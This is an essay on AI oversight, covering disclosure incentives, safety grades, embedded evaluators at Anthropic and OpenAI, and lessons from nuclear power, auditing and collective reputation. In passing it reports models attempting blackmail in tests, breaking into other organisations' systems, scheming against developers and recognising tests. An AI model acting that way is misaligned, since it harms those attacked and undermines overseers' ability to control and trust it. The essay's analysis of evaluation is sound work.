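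Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that a seller can hide bad news by staying silent if buyers aren't sure it has any evidence. AI developers are often in this position. A developer that publishes nothing about whether its models attempt blackmail may have tested for it and disliked the result, or may never have tested.

Requiring all developers to report incidents would help, because staying silent about a known incident would then break a rule. But if developers only have to report what they find, they have a reason not to look. The rule therefore has to specify which tests every developer must run as well as which results they must publish. Reporting how much testing they did would also help, because readers could then compare the number of faults with the effort spent finding them.

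To encourage honesty, US aviation regulators usually waive the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days. AI developers have no such arrangement with customers and journalists.

### Grading the developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They relied mostly on what the companies had published and supplemented it with a survey.

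Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek all failed overall. The industry did worst on existential safety, where the reviewers judged its measures inadequate to keep a sufficiently capable system under human control. They also marked down the four highest-ranked companies for weakening earlier commitments to pause.

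This kind of index partly corrects the disclosure problem, because a company that publishes nothing scores badly. All three companies that failed had also ignored the survey. But rewarding disclosure also makes the index easy to misread, because a company could improve its grade by hiring good policy writers without changing how it trains its models. Reviewers can establish that a company has a rule about monitoring its own AI agents, for example, but they can't observe whether its engineers follow it when they're busy.

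Mistral objects that the index penalises open models, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. The institute is also an advocate in this debate, and several of its reviewers have long worried about advanced AI. That doesn't make their grades wrong, but somebody who cared mainly about everyday reliability would weight the categories differently. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index is already influencing discussions inside the companies. His evidence is that more than half of them now answer the survey. This shows that they care about their grade, but it doesn't show that they have become more careful.

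Graders can test models themselves instead of relying on company documents, but a developer might then train its model on the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes some defences. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs its AILuminate benchmark privately and keeps questions in reserve to replace old ones. Google DeepMind researchers have also described a set-up in which Google can't see the evaluator's questions. Even when the questions are hidden from the developer, the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

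### What restaurant hygiene cards achieved

The best-known evidence that grades can protect the public comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window, with an A for 90 to 100 points, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. After Los Angeles restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards, inspection scores rose and customers responded more to differences in hygiene. Jin and Leslie also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. They argued that restaurants must have become cleaner, because customers moving to cleaner restaurants couldn't explain the whole fall.

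Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the question in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more complete hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report, and found that the 20% fall didn't hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the cards arrived, so illness in Los Angeles was already unusually high and would have fallen anyway. They found the same "effect" when they ran the comparison on other southern counties, which had not changed their grading.

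This criticism is about the illnesses, so the cards may still have made kitchens cleaner. But higher inspection scores are weaker evidence than fewer hospital admissions, because an inspector may hesitate to deny a restaurant an A over a single point.

AI safety grades compare poorly with restaurant hygiene grades. Hygiene inspectors visit the kitchen, while reviewers for the AI Safety Index mostly read what AI companies have written about their own practices. Even with hospital records for the whole of California, economists took 16 years to find out that an influential result was doubtful. For rare AI disasters, there may never be enough data to tell whether better grades mean less harm.

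### Who chooses and pays the inspector

An inspector with inside access can be biased too, especially if the company being inspected hired him. Credit rating agencies are the standard example. They judge how likely a bond is to be repaid, but the bond's issuer usually pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

The rating agencies had argued in their defence that their business depended on their good name. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) tested this argument with a theoretical model in *Rating the Raters*. An agency in the model can earn a fee by giving a bad product a good rating, but it risks losing investors' trust, and with it future fees. They found that reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products are its main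 business, it sometimes inflates ratings, and once its reputation is good enough, it always does.

An AI evaluator that earned most of its income from two or three developers would face the same temptation. Mathis and colleagues suggest that a central platform collect fees from issuers, then choose and pay the rating agency itself, so that issuers cannot reward an agency for a favorable rating.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat already required heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, but each factory chose and paid its own. The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old system, and the other half received a package of changes:

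- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back and repeated some of the measurements, without the auditors knowing in advance which ones.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the engineers found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters.

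Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the new system didn't improve reports simply by attracting honest people. But the experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements or the pay. The factories also faced a regulator that could shut them down, whereas an honest report about an AI developer may reach only customers and journalists, who don't have that power.

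### What evaluators asked for

Outside evaluators of AI have usually had to accept the developer's terms. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell what the report would have contained without that review.

Evaluators also tended to arrive when the model was almost ready for release. Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, meaning that they secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests this late couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company before its release, and much of the risk depends on how the staff monitor it.

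This is the case for the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September 2026. Altman's promise to match Anthropic went as far as "employee-like access". Six days later AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what more than 100 signatories thought such a promise should mean. Evaluators should:

1. have full control over what they write, no significant other business with the developers, and no payment that depends on their findings;
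2. come from several organisations with different expertise, and be free to publish their disagreements;
3. publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board;
4. have protection from lawsuits and loss of funding if they reach unflattering conclusions;
5. have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

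Some of the signatories work for organisations that developers might invite in, so they have an interest in generous terms. But none of the five conditions requires somebody other than the developer to choose the evaluator, which was the first thing the Gujarat experiment changed. Random assignment would be difficult at present because few organisations have the skills, but even a draw among four or five qualified evaluators would prevent a developer from picking the most lenient one.

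Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in late September that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if decision-makers ignored their findings.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic moved first, announcing in October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR had earlier reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, as it recorded at the time. Under the new arrangement, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space. Their access roughly equals that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still cannot see customer data, confidential legal advice or the model's architecture.

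Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. It is setting up three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, starts in the lowest tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic, which seems hard to reconcile with the forum's rule about other business.

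OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- **Apollo** has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns by trial and error. It also intends to test OpenAI's monitoring. Within the chosen run, METR sets its own priorities.
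- **Transluce**, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator has a potential conflict of interest if the company it evaluates might one day buy it.

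The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI differ most on access to people and on what the evaluators may print:

| | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | The same as senior staff doing comparable work | Roughly the same as Anthropic's risk assessors, with some exclusions | Material for agreed questions, about particular models and periods |
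| Staff | Private conversations with relevant staff | Office space inside the company | Only staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Redaction | Through a process with a time limit, and only for a short list of reasons | Narrowly defined, and METR can dispute it in public | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
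| Publication | Full editorial control | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Two reports, but claims based on staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |

OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes. METR's access at OpenAI is narrower than METR wanted. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

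### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI's critics say its outside assessors don't have enough access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can talk substantively. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired him and two colleagues who worked on safety. He calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company is quietly abandoning. Korbak has reason to resent OpenAI, but he knows better than most people what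 investigators need.

OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally. OpenAI also has a legitimate worry about secrets, because every organisation that a developer lets in is another place from which they could leak. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in 2026 and had probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

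Worry about leaks justifies locked-down computers and limits on what evaluators can take away, but it doesn't explain why employees should have to go through OpenAI before talking to evaluators. Evaluators need to hear from an employee who has seen a colleague skip a test, and that employee is unlikely to ask the company's permission to talk.

Apollo did obtain one valuable right. If OpenAI declines to confirm something Apollo learned from staff, Apollo can report that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers then know that OpenAI has evidence it won't release, and they can treat its silence as a bad sign, as in Milgrom's argument. The right will be less useful if OpenAI declines so often for ordinary commercial reasons that readers stop noticing.

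Mowshowitz seems right to welcome the agreements while insisting that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI made that pledge voluntarily and chose credible partners. But by 4 December Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. An inconclusive report would be convenient for OpenAI, which could still say that it had let inspectors in.

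Anthropic's terms for METR are closer to what both companies promised, but Anthropic too chose its own evaluator. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called publicly for embedded evaluators in September, but such a promise is easy to make before the terms are drafted.

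Full access wouldn't guarantee a reliable evaluation. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues observe in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that such tools also need to be evaluated. So d in the earlier calculation depends on evaluators' skill and time as well as their contracts.

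### Whether developers act on what evaluators find

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined what happened after evaluators reported problems. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and extracted 1,120 findings. They classified 211 findings as bad news about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

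For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a proportionate measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company publicly attributed to the finding. Governments did little better, as policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form and only one case led to binding action.

Companies may have fixed some of the problems in the 86% quietly, or fixed them in the next model without mentioning who found them. They have a reason to do so, because publicly crediting the evaluator reminds people of the fault. Casper also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, so he isn't neutral about whether evaluators need more power. Still, customers can't take secret repairs into account when they judge a developer.

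The study recommends formal procedures for how companies respond to findings and how the repairs are checked. Customers could already ask for some of this. For example, a bank that buys a model could require the developer to answer every serious finding in writing within, say, 60 days.

### A checklist for judging an evaluation

A reader who comes across an "independent" evaluation can ask:

- **Who chose the evaluator?** The developer usually did. It is reassuring if the evaluator has published something the developer disliked and has worked there again since.
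- **Where does the evaluator's money come from?** Donations are better than fees from the developer. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, which should make it easier to offend a developer. Look for shareholdings, consulting work and takeover talks as well.
- **Did payment depend on the result?** One developer told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had paid some outside testers, but never on condition of what they found. That is the minimum, and it doesn't remove the hope of being hired again.
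- **Who chose the questions?** An evaluator that can only check the developer's claims may miss the problem that the developer never thought to make a claim about.
- **Which version did they test, and when?** Results for an early version may not apply to the model people are using, and tests of the final version reveal little about what happened during training.
- **Could staff speak to the evaluator in private?** If the developer approved the list of people, treat the absence of complaints as uninformative.
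- **Who had the last word on the text?** Look for a note about legal review. Redactions are less worrying if the evaluator can say where they are and whether they weaken its conclusions.
- **What would have counted as a bad result?** OpenAI itself advises that a useful report should state the claim under test and give evidence that the result is valid. If no result could have embarrassed the developer, a good one means little.
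- **Can anyone check the evaluator?** A second team that repeats even a few of the tests, without warning, makes the rest more believable.
- **What did the developer change afterwards?** Look for a named repair, a date and a retest by somebody other than the developer.

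## When one developer's failure costs all of them

A careful frontier developer can still suffer for a rival's carelessness. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a backlash against the industry could hurt it "even if our own models do not cause such harm", as quoted by Boston 25 News. The company also warned that the rest of the industry may not adopt safety measures like its own, according to NDTV Profit.

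Anthropic's warning about other developers' accidents shows that it thought of the risk, but not how large the risk is, because the warning gives no probability or cost. A company that sells shares in the United States has to disclose what could go wrong, and shareholders may sue over a risk it left out, so a long list is safer than a short one. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, says such lists are common. Anthropic's is still unusually long, at 93 pages compared with SpaceX's 38.

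### How a bad name outlasts the people who earned it

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Jean Tirole, 1996) explains how a group can have a reputation. In his model, outsiders know only part of each member's past conduct, so they also rely on what they know about the group. How much a member gains by behaving well therefore depends partly on how other members behaved before it joined.

Suppose half the firms in an industry cut corners, and a customer who investigates a careless firm finds this out half the time. Out of 100 firms, 75 will look careful, but 25 of those will be careless. A firm with a clean record therefore has a one-in-three chance of being careless. If customers pay a premium only when they are at least 80% sure that a firm is careful, they won't pay it to any firm, including a newcomer that has never cut corners.

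Suppose a tenth of the firms leave each year and newcomers replace them. If every newcomer is careful, it takes four years before customers trust a clean record again. If newcomers can't afford four years of careful work without a premium, they will cut corners and the industry will never recover. Tirole says new members suffer from the "original sin" of their elders. He also shows that a short clean-up may achieve nothing, because it has to last until outsiders start to trust the group.

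In *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem*, King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) called this shared asset a "reputation commons", by analogy with a common pasture that each herder is tempted to overgraze because the others bear most of the damage. They argue that firms have a reputation commons problem when outsiders can't tell them apart but can still punish them, for example with a boycott or a new law. A firm can respond by helping to improve the whole industry's conduct or by making itself easier to distinguish.

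### Why a shared stake isn't enough

Suppose five equal developers each have some chance of a serious accident every year. Extra care would cost one developer $3 billion a year and lower its annual chance of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost that developer $100 billion, and the backlash would cost the industry another $500 billion, split equally among the five.

1. A developer that has an accident loses $100 billion, plus $100 billion as its share of the backlash.
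2. Lowering the chance by one percentage point saves it 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion a year.
3. Care costs $3 billion, so the developer declines.
4. The industry as a whole would have saved 1% of $600 billion, or $6 billion, which is twice what the care costs.

If all five developers took care, each would save $2 billion by lowering its own risk and another $1 billion from each rival lowering its risk, leaving it $3 billion ahead after paying for that care. But a developer that let the other four pay would come out $4 billion ahead. Each would therefore benefit from an agreement to take care, but would gain another $1 billion by breaking it if the others kept to it.

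The temptation grows with the number of developers if the total backlash stays the same:

| Equal developers | Yearly saving to the one that takes care | Yearly saving to the industry | Does it pay for the care alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.7 | 6 | No |
| 5 | 2.0 | 6 | No |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6 | No |

(Savings are in billions of dollars; care costs 3.)

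If developers differ in size, a large one may take care even though the small ones don't. It breaks even on taking care when it bears 40% of the backlash.

Careless rivals weaken the incentive further, because an industry can lose its reputation only once. Suppose each of the other four developers has a 20% chance of an accident this year. The chance that none of them has one is only 41%, so a developer that takes care may be protecting a reputation that another will ruin anyway. Its expected saving falls from $2 billion to about $1.4 billion. A developer might therefore copy a rival's carelessness even if it isn't worried about falling behind.

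A shared reputation gives a developer more reason to fund safety research and give away the results than to delay a release. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the industry's reputation as a collective-action problem. He also thinks developers do too little safety research, partly because rivals get much of the benefit. In this example, though, sharing a reputation makes developers more willing to fund that research. If $3 billion of research lowered all five developers' risk by one point, the developer that paid for it would save $6 billion, because its rivals' accidents hurt it too. It would prefer that somebody else paid, but it would fund the research itself rather than go without.

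These figures leave out harm to the public. Suppose an accident also did $1 trillion of damage to other people. Lowering the chance of an accident by one percentage point would then be worth $16 billion a year to developers and the public combined. Care that cost $8 billion would be well worth it, but even five developers acting as one would refuse to pay, because they would save only $6 billion. Courts could make a developer pay for the damage, but only until its money ran out. Insurance may not cover the rest, because Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

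### Volkswagen's rivals and the toymakers

In September 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) measures how the scandal spilled over to the other German makes, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart. It compares their American sales with those of non-German makes before and after the news, and also models how buyers choose between cars.

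The paper estimated that the Volkswagen emissions scandal cost the other German carmakers about 105,000 US sales, worth $7.7 billion. An earlier version had put the loss at about 76,000 vehicles and $5.2 billion, so the figure depends on the method. Most of the loss came from damage to the German makers' shared reputation. Buyers also turned away from diesel cars, which added to the loss, while some customers who left Volkswagen bought another German car, which partly offset it.

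American buyers who suspected Mercedes-Benz in 2015 made a reasonable guess from the conduct of another company with similar technology. In 2020 Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle US claims that it had cheated on diesel emissions too.

The second case is the wave of toy recalls in the United States in 2007, mostly of toys made in China that contained too much lead. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009) found in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* that makers that had recalled nothing still sold about 25% fewer infant and preschool toys than expected that Christmas. But when a company recalled one type of toy, sales of its other types didn't fall disproportionately. The evidence comes from a single Christmas, when the American economy was weakening, though a weak economy alone wouldn't reduce sales specifically of the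 types of toy that companies had recalled.

Parents seem to have blamed the type of toy more than the company that made it. Customers might react to AI the same way. If one developer's agent broke into a hospital's network, businesses might distrust every developer's agents but keep using that developer's chatbot.

The toy recalls also led to regulation. In 2008 Congress limited lead in children's products and required independent testing, even for manufacturers that had never recalled anything. The following year Mattel, which had recalled millions of toys, won permission to use its own laboratories, while small toymakers faced the cost of outside ones. New rules can therefore burden a careful company more than the company whose failure prompted them.

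### When a rival's failure is good for business

Customers who leave a disgraced company often go to its competitors. In the five-developer example, suppose $80 billion of the $100 billion that the failing developer loses is business that moves to the other four, $20 billion to each. They are still much worse off if the backlash costs each of them $100 billion, but if it costs each only $10 billion, they profit from the accident and would have no commercial reason to help a rival avoid one.

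Both effects can follow the same event. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) examined other airlines' share prices after a crash. Share prices did better at airlines that shared many routes with the crashed airline than at those that shared few. We would expect this if some passengers switched to a rival where they could and others flew less.

Lang and Stulz (1992) found a similar mixture when companies announced bankruptcy. Competitors lost about 1% of their value on average, but they gained in industries with few firms and little debt. Bankruptcy isn't misconduct, so this is only a rough guide. Frontier AI has few firms, which makes gains for rivals more likely. But developers have committed to enormous future spending on computing power, which, like debt, could make them vulnerable to a general loss of confidence.

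After a failure, customers have good reason to switch if they think the problem is particular to one company, but less reason if they think its rivals have the same problem. Rivals also gain little from customers switching if lawmakers respond by restricting all developers.

### Whether the public tells AI developers apart

Some people clearly do tell developers apart, as the reaction to OpenAI's Pentagon deal showed. It's much harder to tell them apart by their models' technical faults, which may really be similar. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and models from several developers resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests. Someone who hears of such a fault in one developer's model has some reason to suspect the others, as with Volkswagen and Mercedes.

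Pollsters have mostly asked about AI companies as a group. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans, in which 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey from the same month in which people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own. These answers show that the industry has a poor collective reputation, but a respondent could still trust one developer much more than another.

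An experiment inside a poll would be more informative. The pollster could tell half the respondents, chosen at random, about an incident at OpenAI, and then ask everyone how much they trust Anthropic and Google. If the people who heard about the incident trusted Anthropic less than the others did, that would be evidence of a harmful spillover. If they trusted Anthropic more, that would suggest that Anthropic gains from the contrast.

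It's also unclear how much recent incidents have hurt the industry's reputation. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. But Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that favourable views of AI rose from 42% to 46% in the month to early October, while unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%. During those weeks, OpenAI was disclosing new failures and pausing its training. These changes in opinion are small and may be partly due to chance.

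Question wording makes a bigger difference than any of these changes. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys. In Pew's, 9% of people were more excited than concerned about AI, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. The middle answer explains some of the gap between Pew's 9% and Navigator's 46%.

People also buy from industries they dislike. Navigator Research found that more Americans use AI every week than view it favourably. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI companies, but that tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. Tobacco companies have remained very profitable, but they face heavy taxes and advertising bans. If AI follows that pattern, a bad collective reputation will harm developers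 more through political action than through lost customers.

### Whether new rules would fall on everyone

Safety laws usually cover a whole class of companies, as California's Senate Bill 53 does with large frontier developers. Governments can also single out one company. The Pentagon's designation applied only to Anthropic, and California sued only OpenAI over its incidents. By contrast, a coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers together, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

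A rule that applies to every developer doesn't cost them all the same. If a new law required tests that Anthropic already runs, it would mostly raise costs for Anthropic's rivals. A careful developer might therefore welcome regulation that its prospectus lists as a risk, unless the law also stopped work the developer considered safe.

Restrictions have public support. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. But The Straits Times reported that little federal action had followed and that President Trump favoured fast development.

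Fear of regulation can make an industry careful only if its members believe that a government would act. If developers expect an accident to bring few new rules, they have a smaller shared stake in preventing one. Suppose they expect the backlash to cost the industry $100 billion instead of $500 billion. One developer's extra care would then save the whole industry only $2 billion a year, less than the $3 billion it costs. Even developers that trusted one another completely would decide against the extra care.

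### Whether careful developers gain by standing apart

Developers would have less need of an agreement if outsiders could tell which of them was careless. Suppose an accident still costs the industry $600 billion, but customers and lawmakers put more of the blame on the developer responsible. If that developer bears half the loss, care saves it $3 billion a year, which covers the cost. Good evidence about each developer's conduct solves part of the free-riding problem, though it does nothing about harm to the public.

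Anthropic already tries to stand apart from its rivals by emphasising safety to its business customers. Even after months of alarming disclosures, investors didn't seem worried that those rivals' failures would hurt it. It sold shares at $83 each in November, above the $70 to $78 it had expected. On 19 November they opened at $111.50, and the company's value reached about $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But its revenue for the first nine months of the year had also grown from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion, so we can't tell from the share price whether investors valued its reputation for safety or simply its growth.

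The listing does make the spillover easier to measure. The next time OpenAI discloses a serious incident, researchers can calculate the abnormal return on Anthropic's shares. A fall of 1% would mean that investors expected the shared damage to Anthropic to exceed the business it gained from OpenAI by about $20 billion. Google's and Meta's shares would be less informative because both companies do so much besides AI. In June, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) predicted that bad news in either Anthropic's or OpenAI's prospectus would immediately affect how investors saw the other. PitchBook was mainly discussing profit margins, however, and investors may group the two companies on margins without thinking them equally careful.

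A developer that tries to distinguish itself by being frank about AI's dangers may also harm the industry's reputation. Anthropic's prospectus says that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and one of its safety researchers, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10%, as Wang and Soni report. Some people will trust Anthropic more for admitting this, but others may conclude that nobody should be building the technology. Rivals might prefer that Anthropic said less, but the public would then lose a warning from people who know the systems well.

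Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down alone. A developer in the five-firm example would make the same choice. But on the day of the listing, Amodei went further, promising that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not give in to business pressure. Taken literally, this promise commits Anthropic to being careful whatever its rivals do, but it lets Anthropic decide when it is confident enough.

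## What nuclear power and chemicals show about enforcing shared standards

Each developer is tempted to leave care to the others, so an agreement to take care would need somebody to enforce it. Two American industries, nuclear power and chemicals, tried to regulate themselves after a disaster at one company had damaged the rest. Writers on self-regulation usually treat nuclear power as the success and chemicals as the failure, although the evidence for the failure is stronger.

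### Three Mile Island and the hostages

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake when a similar valve stuck open there eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

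Utilities that had done nothing wrong still had reason to worry, because the public could close every reactor and get its electricity from coal or gas instead. One chief executive told the others, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (quoted in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, Taylor and Wolak, 2012). A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also tied the companies together financially, in what the blogger Jack Devanney calls a "suicide pact". If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute.

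By December 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, trains staff and circulates lessons from mishaps. The standard account of how it works is by Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), who considers it a surprising success. An inspection leads to a grade in four steps:

1. A team visits the plant. It includes experienced people on loan from other utilities, and it examines the staff's knowledge, the equipment, the procedures and the management.
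2. INPO briefs the utility's chief executive on the findings, in front of his own managers.
3. INPO gives the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5.
4. Once a year, INPO's president gathers all the chief executives in a room and shows them everybody's grades, by name. The best receive a plaque, and the worst have to sit through a frank discussion of their problems.

One chief executive told Rees that the slides hit you "right between the eyeballs" and called the method "management by embarrassment". By 2010 INPO had carried out more than 1,200 of these inspections, about one every two years at each plant. A nuclear executive quoted by Claims Journal (2010) said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

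The public never sees the grades. At first INPO sent its written reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame the plants that lagged behind. Rees read dozens of them and found that the inspectors had softened their criticism because the chief executives who controlled INPO were nervous about what the reports might reveal. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, who later ran INPO, believes this made discussions of a plant's problems more candid.

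INPO's approach complicates the case for having AI evaluators publish everything. Publication lets customers punish a careless developer, but it also gives the developer a reason to dispute the report's wording, as OpenAI's legal review of METR's report suggests. INPO relies on a chief executive's reputation among people who understand reactors rather than on customers, because those people can judge how well a plant is run and electricity customers cannot.

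INPO's independence has limits too. Its founders considered filling the board with people from outside the industry but decided that utilities wouldn't accept its authority, so industry executives run it. But they don't control everything INPO does. According to INPO slides published by the think tank CSIS, the industry helps develop standards but INPO decides on them.

Utilities also can't easily leave INPO. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney says a plant that didn't belong would be nearly impossible to insure. Ellis lists insurance rates among the ways INPO holds its members to account, so a bad grade can cost a utility money as well as embarrass it.

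### Peach Bottom

In the 1980s, problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant tested whether the nuclear industry would act against one of its own companies. INPO's inspectors found that the plant's managers were unwilling to enforce standards and that head office gave little support for change. A year later, they again found serious problems. INPO's president eventually wrote the company's chief executive a stern letter and met him privately, but inspectors still found many faults on their next visit.

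INPO then formed an industry panel, which harshly criticised the company's senior management. The board pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO had asked for, and the plant's safety improved. Taylor and Wolak, who take the story from Rees, say that observers often cite it as the first proof that INPO could make a member obey.

But the federal regulator also played a part. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, had ordered Peach Bottom to shut down on 31 March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. When the managers left the following year, the plant had produced no electricity for months and couldn't reopen without the NRC's permission.

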